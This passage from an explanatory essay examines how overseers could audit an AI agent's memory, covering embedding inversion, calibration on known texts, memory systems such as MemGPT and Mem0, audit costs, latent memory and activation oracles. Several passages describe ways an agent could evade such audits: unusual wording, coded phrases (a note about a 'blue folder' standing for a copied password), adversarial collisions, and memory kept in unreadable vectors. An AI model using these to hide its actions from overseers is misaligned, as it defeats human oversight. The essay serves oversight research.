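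That test requires an encoder to represent which numbers are above a threshold, which is harder than representing the number itself, so an embedding could contain the 20% and still fail. Deng and colleagues also tried to predict the number directly from each answer's embedding with linear regression, and this result may be more encouraging than they suggest. They report adjusted R² values from 1.01 to 4.98 and interpret higher values as better predictions. But R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, can't exceed 1. The adjusted version can exceed 1 only when the regression has more inputs than there are test examples, as it did here, with 300 test answers and at least 384 numbers per embedding.

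If the researchers used the standard formula for adjusted R², the ordinary R² for text-embedding-3-small is about 0.88, which means a typical error of about a third of the spread of the numbers. Among embeddings of the same length, a higher reported adjusted R² would indicate a worse prediction. The embeddings therefore seem to contain at least the rough size of a number, although cosine similarity barely reflects it.

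### Testing one detail at a time

When a reconstruction seems nearly right, an analyst can test a doubtful detail by changing it and re-embedding the text. If the reconstruction contains "a 10% discount", they can try every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and see which version's embedding is most similar to the stored one. They can also test the text with and without "not", or try each name from a list of customers.

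If none of the variants reaches the ceiling, some other part of the text is wrong, and the best variant is only a clue, because a wrong number could score highest by offsetting an error elsewhere. A lead in the fourth decimal place also means little in a store with added noise, because the noise can shift scores by more than that.

The candidates that a beam search keeps can also show which details are uncertain. If the eight best guesses have nearly equal scores but give three different surnames, the embedding hasn't determined the name. Agreement among them is weaker evidence that the name is right, because all eight come from the same inverter and may share its biases.

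### Unrelated texts with similar scores

The re-embedding test would be much less useful if unrelated texts often had nearly the same embedding. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, showed that an attacker with white-box access to a model can create unrelated texts that the model scores as similar to a chosen input. To keep the texts unrelated, they banned the input's content words and at least 500 other words that the model scored as most similar to the input.

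Their search uses gradients to adjust blends of words, as Song and Raghunathan's did, but it looks for an unrelated text that gets a high similarity score. One version produces gibberish. Given a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, it produced a string of words that begins with paying off a mortgage, which the model classified as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. Another version uses a language model to produce more natural text.

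Most of the models in the study read both texts together and output a score, so their results don't concern embeddings. The test closest to a vector store used a model that picks the next line of a chat by comparing an embedding of the conversation with an embedding of each possible reply. The gibberish ranked first among the replies 99.8% of the time, and the more natural text 86.0% of the time.

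These gibberish texts scored higher on average than the correct replies (23.8 versus 17.1). But the model used the dot product, which has no upper limit and grows with the length of the vectors. A high score therefore doesn't show that two embeddings are identical, or even that their cosine similarity is close to 1.

Morris and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' work but found no evidence that collisions cause problems for vec2text. They suggest that either collisions don't occur in this setting or the model has learned to avoid writing them. The two findings are compatible because the methods differ. Song and colleagues used the target model's weights to search for deceptive texts among all possible strings of words, most of which nobody would write. Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of ordinary passages with a model trained to write ordinary passages. Such a model is unlikely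 to produce a deceptive string by accident, and the original text is unlikely to be one unless somebody planted it.

ZSinvert lies between these cases because it searches directly for high similarity, but only among words that a language model proposes. Before correction, its outputs for GTE have a similarity of 0.97 but an F1 of 38, which shows that a search can closely match an embedding without finding the right words. These outputs are usually still about the same subject as the original.

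Song and colleagues also tested whether a language model could filter out the deceptive texts by how improbable they were. This worked well for gibberish, but the filter had to discard 95% of the genuine sentences to remove 90% of the more natural deceptive texts in a set of paraphrases. An overseer who suspects that someone has planted such texts therefore can't rely on fluency as a check, and should give little weight to readings that score well below the ceiling.

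### Calibrating on records with known text

A score's meaning depends on the encoder, the length of the texts and the search, so a reader has to work it out for the store in question. They can do this by inverting records whose text they already know. Some records may still have their text field, and others may match an entry in the operator's logs. If too few records have known text, the reader can write texts in the same style and embed them.

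1. Collect several hundred known texts that match the unknown records in subject, length and storage format, and keep them out of the inverter's training data.
2. Invert their embeddings with the same settings that will be used for the unknown records, and note each reconstruction's similarity to its target.
3. Compare each reconstruction with the true text. Record whether it matches exactly and whether it gets the topic right.
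4. Check every name, number and negation in the reconstruction, and count those that are wrong. Count details missing from the reconstruction separately.
5. Group the results into bands by similarity, and calculate the error rates in each band.
6. Decide which error rate is acceptable for each use, and set the thresholds before reading the unknown records.

The details in the reconstruction matter most in step 4 because they are what the reader will see. Names are safe to quote from a method that finds only half of them but gets those right, and unsafe to quote from one that finds them all but invents an equal number.

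The following numbers are invented. An overseer inverts 1,000 known records from an agent's store and gets these results.

| Similarity | Records | Exact match | Topic right | Names wrong | Numbers wrong | Negations wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 or higher | 180 | 178 (99%) | 180 (100%) | 0 of 120 | 1 of 150 (1%) | 0 of 40 |
| 0.99 to 0.9995 | 240 | 24 (10%) | 238 (99%) | 18 of 160 (11%) | 45 of 180 (25%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
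| 0.95 to 0.99 | 330 | 0 | 307 (93%) | 88 of 220 (40%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Below 0.95 | 250 | 0 | 150 (60%) | 112 of 160 (70%) | 153 of 180 (85%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The overseer wants to quote a record only if the error rate for each kind of detail is below 5%. Only the top band qualifies, but its sample of negations is too small to confirm this. When a check finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 7.5% for 40 negations. The overseer tests another 40 from the same band and finds no errors, which lowers the limit to just under 4%. The threshold for quoting is then 0.9995.

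Recognising a topic requires much less precision. If the overseer accepts a 10% error rate for topics, the threshold can be 0.95, which includes three quarters of the records instead of 18%.

Suppose an unknown record is then reconstructed as *Dana told the agent to book two rooms for Friday*, with a similarity of 0.993. The overseer can flag it as a booking that probably involves Dana, but shouldn't quote it, because only one in ten reconstructions in this similarity band is an exact match. The true text might say "seats" instead of "rooms", and the counts of errors in names, numbers and negations wouldn't include that mistake.

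One of the Enron emails that Zhang and colleagues inverted with ZSinvert is an example of a reading at this level. In an email about St. Lucie County, the writer said they were printing and were excited about a picture making money. The reconstruction mentioned all of these things, but it began with congratulations that weren't in the original. It would be good enough for sorting the email into a folder, but anyone who quoted it would attribute invented words to the writer.

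When a topic is rare, most flags for it can be false alarms, even if the inverter seldom errs. Suppose 20 of 20,000 records contain passwords, and the inverter wrongly produces a password in 1% of the others. Even if it finds all 20, about 200 of the 220 flagged records will be false alarms. The overseer should look for a flagged record's original text, in a log or on the user's machine, before acting on the flag.

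## What overseers could read in an agent's memory

Most agents with a vector store keep the text of each memory beside its embedding, so an overseer can usually read the memory without inverting the embedding. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), which describes simulated characters that talk to one another, defines a memory item as "just a string-embedding pair". The agent uses the embedding to find the record, then passes the string to the language model.

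### What agent memory systems store

*Generative Agents* (2023) is an early example, with 25 simulated characters in a small town. Each memory is a description in plain English, with the times when the software created it and last accessed it. When a character has to decide what to do, the software scores every memory:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scales each memory's recency, importance and relevance scores to between 0 and 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the memory was last retrieved. A language model rates importance from 1, for events like brushing teeth, to 10, for events like a break-up. Relevance, the only score that uses embeddings, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and a description of the current situation. The software puts the memories with the highest overall scores into the model's prompt as text.

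A recent or important memory can therefore come up even when its embedding is far from that of the current situation. To predict what such an agent will recall, an overseer also needs the timestamps and importance ratings.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the language model decide what to save. When a conversation fills about 70% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), the software warns the model, which can then write important points to archival storage, a database for text of any length. When the window is full, the software replaces some of the messages, for example half, with a summary. The removed messages stay indefinitely in a second database, recall storage. An overseer can use recall storage to compare what the agent saw with what it chose to save, or as the log for looking up known texts.

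Letta grew out of MemGPT and works in a similar way. According to Letta's *Searching & Querying*, a search of archival memory gives the agent the stored text, its tags, a timestamp and ranking scores. The agent doesn't receive the embedding.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves short facts instead of messages. A language model extracts facts from each new exchange, and the software uses embeddings to find the ten most similar facts already in the store. The model uses those to choose whether to add, update or delete a fact, or do nothing. Mem0's current documentation describes an automatic process that only adds facts, so if a user moves from Austin to Seattle, the store keeps both the old fact and the new one. The documentation calls the database of text facts "the source of truth" and uses the vector database only for similarity search. Some operators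 keep the text and embeddings together. For example, MongoDB's guide to running Mem0 puts the text and a 1,536-number embedding in the same collection.

A Mem0 record contains the model's account of a conversation, which may leave things out. In the test by Chhikara and colleagues, conversations averaged 26,000 tokens and the facts extracted from them about 7,000. *MemMachine* (2026) warns that this kind of aggressive compression risks losing critical detail. An overseer can't tell from the stored text or its embedding what the model left out, so checking a user's exact words requires the transcript.

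Some 2026 systems keep memories in ordinary files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that this open-source agent writes plain text notes to its user's disk and that "there is no hidden state". A search index can hold embeddings of the notes, but users can delete the index and rebuild it from the files. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, the agent takes a turn to save notes. The messages from that turn never appear in the chat, so an overseer has to read the files to see what the agent saved.

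Anthropic's *Memory tool* also uses a directory of files, which Claude models can create, change and delete. For agents that Anthropic hosts, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records every change and shows which agent and session a memory came from. Developers can redact content from this log, so an overseer should ask whether anyone has.

### When an overseer needs inversion

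A language model that reads text can't use an embedding by itself. If an agent's store contains no text, there are three likely explanations:

- The text is somewhere else, as in Cursor's design, where the code stays on the user's machine.
- The software uses only the similarity scores, for example to detect duplicates.
- The model takes the vectors directly as input.

In the first case, the overseer should ask for the text. Inversion is for when nobody can or will supply it, for example because the operator deleted it or only a copy of the vectors survives.

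An overseer can also check whether the stored text is the one the embedding came from by embedding the text again. If the new embedding matches the stored one as closely as the storage format allows, the text and the stored embedding agree. Checking 100,000 records of 50 tokens each would cost about 50 cents at OpenAI's 2023 price.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a new version of the encoder, a label the software added before the text, or an edit to the text without an update to the embedding. After such an edit, inverting the old embedding could recover some of the earlier wording. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* concludes that nobody should trust stored vectors blindly. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports that vectors can carry content absent from the matching text.

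### Five premises of the hopeful argument

Suppose the text is missing and nobody can supply it. The argument that an overseer could still read the agent's memory has five premises:

1. An encoder computed the stored vectors from text.
2. The overseer can use that encoder.
3. The records are short enough to reconstruct.
4. The reconstructions are accurate enough for the overseer's purpose.
5. The recovered text shows what the agent uses the record for.

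The premise that stored vectors are computed from text holds by design for the vector stores in Generative Agents, Letta and Mem0, though what that text says can vary. A second version of Mem0 stores a graph in which each person, place or object has its own embedding. Inverting one of these could give a name such as San Francisco, but not the fact that Alice lives there, which is recorded in the graph's labels. The premise fails when a model builds vectors for its own later use from its internal states instead of from text, as in some systems with latent memory, where the model takes stored vectors directly as input.

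Overseers are well placed to get access to the encoder, because the operator chose it and can name it. Letta stores the encoder's name in every record, and its search documentation names OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. OpenClaw uses OpenAI's embeddings by default but supports many other providers and local models. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agent memory systems, ran MemGPT with bge-small-en-v1.5, an encoder that anyone can download.

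If the provider might withdraw a commercial encoder before an audit, the overseer should train an inverter or collect training pairs while the encoder is still available. For an open encoder, keeping a copy is enough.

**Length.** Packer and colleagues assume an average message of about 50 tokens, and the turns in Chhikara and colleagues' test conversations average about 43. In vec2text's results for ada-002, recovery drops quickly around these lengths. Extracted facts are much shorter. In Mem0's documentation, for example, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats".

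Other records are far too long for inversion. The AMA-Bench researchers stored the whole record of a task in MemGPT's archival storage as one block of text. Letta's *Archival memory* recommends this storage for reports, technical manuals and old conversation logs. Software can split such documents into chunks, but the chunk size that works best for search may work poorly for inversion.

Chhikara and colleagues tested chunks of 128 to 8,192 tokens as an alternative to extracted facts. When the software retrieved two chunks per question, a language model judged 61.0% of the answers correct with 256-token chunks and 60.5% with 8,192-token chunks, so an operator could reasonably choose either size. A 256-token chunk is twice as long as the longest passages in the vec2text tests, and recovery was already poor for those. At 15 bits per token, an 8,192-token chunk would need two and a half times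 as many bits as a 1,536-number embedding holds, so only very predictable text of that length could be recovered word for word.

No published inversion test appears to have used real agent memories. The closest evidence comes from Elaasar and Lopes, who attacked text-embedding-3-small, the encoder that Letta's documentation names. They recovered 24.5% of short general instructions exactly, using a much lighter search than vec2text used for its best results.

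An inverter should do well on Mem0's facts because many would begin with the same few words, such as "User prefers". But an overseer needs the words that vary. If an inverter returned "User prefers window seats" when the stored fact was "User prefers aisle seats", three of the four words would be right. That would be enough to sort the record under travel, but not to learn which seat the user prefers. Measuring error rates on records with known text shows which of these uses a reading can support.

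A more serious objection is that the records an overseer most wants to read may be the hardest to reconstruct. Inverters tend to replace unusual details with common ones, and an agent with something to hide might choose unusual wording. Re-embedding the reconstruction partly addresses this, because text with the wrong wording usually doesn't fully match the stored embedding. The overseer may still be unable to recover the record, but can then tell that the reconstruction is wrong and look for another source.

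Even if overseers can read a record perfectly, they may not be able to tell how the agent will use it. In *Generative Agents*, the characters periodically write reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from earlier memories. The researchers asked a character named Klaus to choose someone he knew to spend an hour with. Using only his observations, he chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he saw most often. When he also had reflections about his passion for research, he chose Maria, who shared it, even though the records about Wolfgang hadn't changed.

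The purpose of some records is clear from their text. OpenClaw's documentation recommends that a note affecting future actions include when it applies, when it expires and who authorised it. One of its examples is an instruction to later sessions not to edit a program until a migration plan is ready. A fact such as "User prefers aisle seats" has no such instructions, and its effect depends on when the agent retrieves it.

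The overseer can answer this objection by logging retrievals. Knowing which records entered the prompt before an action narrows down what could have influenced that action. If the overseer can rerun the agent, removing one record and comparing the results gives stronger evidence.

Coded language is harder to deal with. If an agent writes "the blue folder is ready" to mean that it has copied a password, accurate inversion returns a sentence about a folder. Overseers would have the same problem reading the original text, but inversion can make it worse by replacing the code phrase with something more ordinary.

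### What an audit would cost

Consider an operator who has lost the text of 100,000 records but can still query the encoder. Zhang and colleagues needed 90 seconds per record to run ZSinvert on one A40 graphics card, with nine rounds of about ten seconds each. Reading every record would therefore take

100,000 × 90 seconds = 9,000,000 seconds = 2,500 GPU-hours

Reconstructing the text of about 100,000 memories would take 104 days on one GPU, or 25 hours on a hundred. A few agents together could realistically have that many, since Letta gives examples of single agents with over 30,000 archival memories. Reconstructing 30,000 would take 750 GPU-hours.

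Zhang and colleagues found that token F1 levelled off after about six rounds, so an overseer could stop there and lose little accuracy. They used three rounds for the Enron emails, where they wanted sensitive information rather than exact wording. The table compares these settings with reading only some of the records. The 2% figure is invented.

| Plan | Records read | Time per record | GPU-hours |
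|---|---|---|---|
| All records, nine rounds | 100,000 | 90 seconds | 2,500 |
| All records, six rounds | 100,000 | 60 seconds | 1,667 |
| All records, three rounds | 100,000 | 30 seconds | 833 |
| The 2% that the overseer flags, nine rounds | 2,000 | 90 seconds | 50 |
| The flagged 2% and 1,000 random records, nine rounds | 3,000 | 90 seconds | 75 |

These times are for texts cut to 32 tokens, and longer records would take longer.

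A trained inverter takes less compute to read all the records at this scale. Elaasar and Lopes needed about four seconds per text for commercial encoders, or 111 GPU-hours for 100,000 records. Training their inverter and corrector took between 160 and 315 GPU-hours. The total is at most 430 GPU-hours, and the overseer can reuse the models on other stores that use the same encoder.

Flagging saves the most, but the overseer needs a way to choose records before reading them. They can first look up logged texts and set aside every record that matches one. For the rest, they can describe what worries them, such as "login details for a server", embed the description and search the vector store for the nearest records. The search takes very little compute because the store is built for such queries.

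Such a search finds only what the overseer thought to look for. It can also miss important distinctions, because encoders place "the user approved the payment" close to "the user did not approve the payment". Reading some records at random helps with both weaknesses. If 1,000 random readings reveal no problem, the share of problem records could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 of the 100,000. That limit assumes the readings are good enough for the overseer to recognise a problem.

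### Memory that was never text

The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes memory made of text and similar units as "visible and editable". It contrasts this with memory in a model's own parameters, which an audit of a vector store would not cover. An overseer also can't simply open and read latent memory.

A language model's input is a sequence of token vectors, and a system with latent memory adds further vectors to it. *ElasticMem* (2026) writes the resulting input as

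X = [E(x₁), …, E(x_T), z₁, …, z_B]

Here E(x₁) to E(x_T) are the vectors for the T tokens of the prompt, and z₁ to z_B are the memory vectors. The memory vectors don't have to match any word in the vocabulary, and the process never turns them into words.

Developers have practical reasons to prefer storing an agent's memories as vectors instead of text. According to *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of methods that work with a model's internal vectors, text memories make prompts longer and are harder to improve through training. For agents that work with images, describing a screen or a room in words also loses details of layout and timing.

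Latent memory can also improve an agent's performance. *Memorilla* (2026) tested an agent on TextWorld, text-based games in which the player explores rooms and uses objects to reach a goal. The agent completed 37.5% of new games in at least one of three attempts when it had latent memory of its earlier turns, compared with 25.0% when it had its full history as text. The test covered only one kind of game, but a gain of that size would give developers a reason to adopt the method.

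Researchers use the term "latent memory" for systems that differ in how much their vectors derive from text. *NextMem* (2026) converts written facts into vectors and trains the system to reconstruct the facts from them. *FlashMem* (2026) builds memory by reusing internal states that the model computed during its task, and describes the contents as "abstract reasoning patterns".

| Vectors | Where they come from | What an overseer could check a reading against |
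|---|---|---|
| Memorilla's store | An encoder that processes each turn or document chunk | The original text, if someone kept it |
| Memorilla's input to the model | A trained network that combines the store with the current query | No matching text |
| NextMem's store | Written facts | The original fact, if someone kept it |
| FlashMem's memory | The model's own internal states | The task history, which may not state what the model concluded |

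The stores in Memorilla and NextMem still satisfy the hopeful argument's first premise, but FlashMem's memory doesn't. A log of the task would help confirm where FlashMem's vectors came from, because rerunning the same model on the same history should produce the same vectors. However, the history shows only what the agent saw and did, and the memory may contain a conclusion that the agent never wrote down.

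This is also why re-embedding can't confirm a reading. Suppose a memory from a game means roughly "the north door is locked, so try the cellar", and an overseer proposes that sentence. Running it through the model would produce internal states different from the stored ones, because the stored states also depended on everything that came before. Even the right reading would therefore not score 1, and there is no original wording to compare it with.

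An overseer could instead test the agent's behaviour by replacing the memory vectors with the proposed sentence and checking whether the agent still acts the same way. Matching behaviour across many situations would support that reading of the vectors, but they could still contain something that affects behaviour only in untested situations.

### Decoding a model's internal vectors into language

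Researchers have started training language models to describe the internal vectors, or activations, of other language models. In a 2024 approach called LatentQA, a language model answers questions about activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) builds on it by training such models, which it calls activation oracles, on a larger and more varied set of data. In the version that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It works as follows:

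1. The software runs a text through the model under study and records one vector per token at layer 18.
2. It inserts these vectors at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt.
3. The overseer adds a question, and the oracle writes an answer.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three kinds of data in the standard training recipe: conversations about activations, classification questions with two possible answers, and examples in which the oracle receives the activations of some tokens and predicts the tokens that came before or after them. The prediction examples need no human labels because the text contains the answers.

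An oracle can answer many different questions without a new tool for each one. *Activation Oracles* also tests a task close to reading latent memory, in which the oracle must state information that the activations encode but the text doesn't mention. The activations come from fine-tuned models, which were not used to train the oracle. Researchers can check the answers because they know what the fine-tuning taught the model, but an overseer reading an agent's latent memory would have no known answers to check against.

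If an oracle reports nothing harmful in a memory, that is only weak evidence that the memory is harmless. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle may not mention something the activations contain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* finds faults in the conversational data and the token-prediction task. It proposes improvements that include a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and training on text the model wrote itself.

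These oracles read states from inside a model, whereas systems such as ElasticMem supply memory vectors at its input, so an oracle would probably need further training to read them. An overseer could measure the oracle's accuracy by giving the agent known facts, letting it form memories and questioning the oracle about those memories. The measured error rate would apply to facts of that kind, but the rate might be much higher for plans or conclusions the agent reached without prompting.

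### Whether latent memory will stay readable

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine advanced models that reason and remember in vectors instead of text. Researchers in the scenario can no longer follow a model's thinking by reading what it writes. They have to use interpretability tools that reveal only part of its thoughts, or ask the model to translate and summarise them, which is poor evidence if the model is untrustworthy.

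Research on activation decoders offers some hope that overseers could read an agent's memory vectors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* presents its work as part of a wider effort to train models that explain internal activations in ordinary language. Because much of the training data needs no human labels, developers could train a new decoder for each new model. Kuratov and colleagues recovered 1,568 tokens from one vector, but this gives only limited support to the hope of reading an agent's memory. They had fitted the vector to the text, whereas an agent's memory vectors need only help it with its task.

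Developers could design agents' memory to be readable. *NextMem* does this for facts by training memory vectors that the system can decode into the original text. An overseer of such an agent would have a decoder from the start and could test it on facts they already know. Successful reconstruction would show that a vector contains the fact, but the vector could still contain other information.
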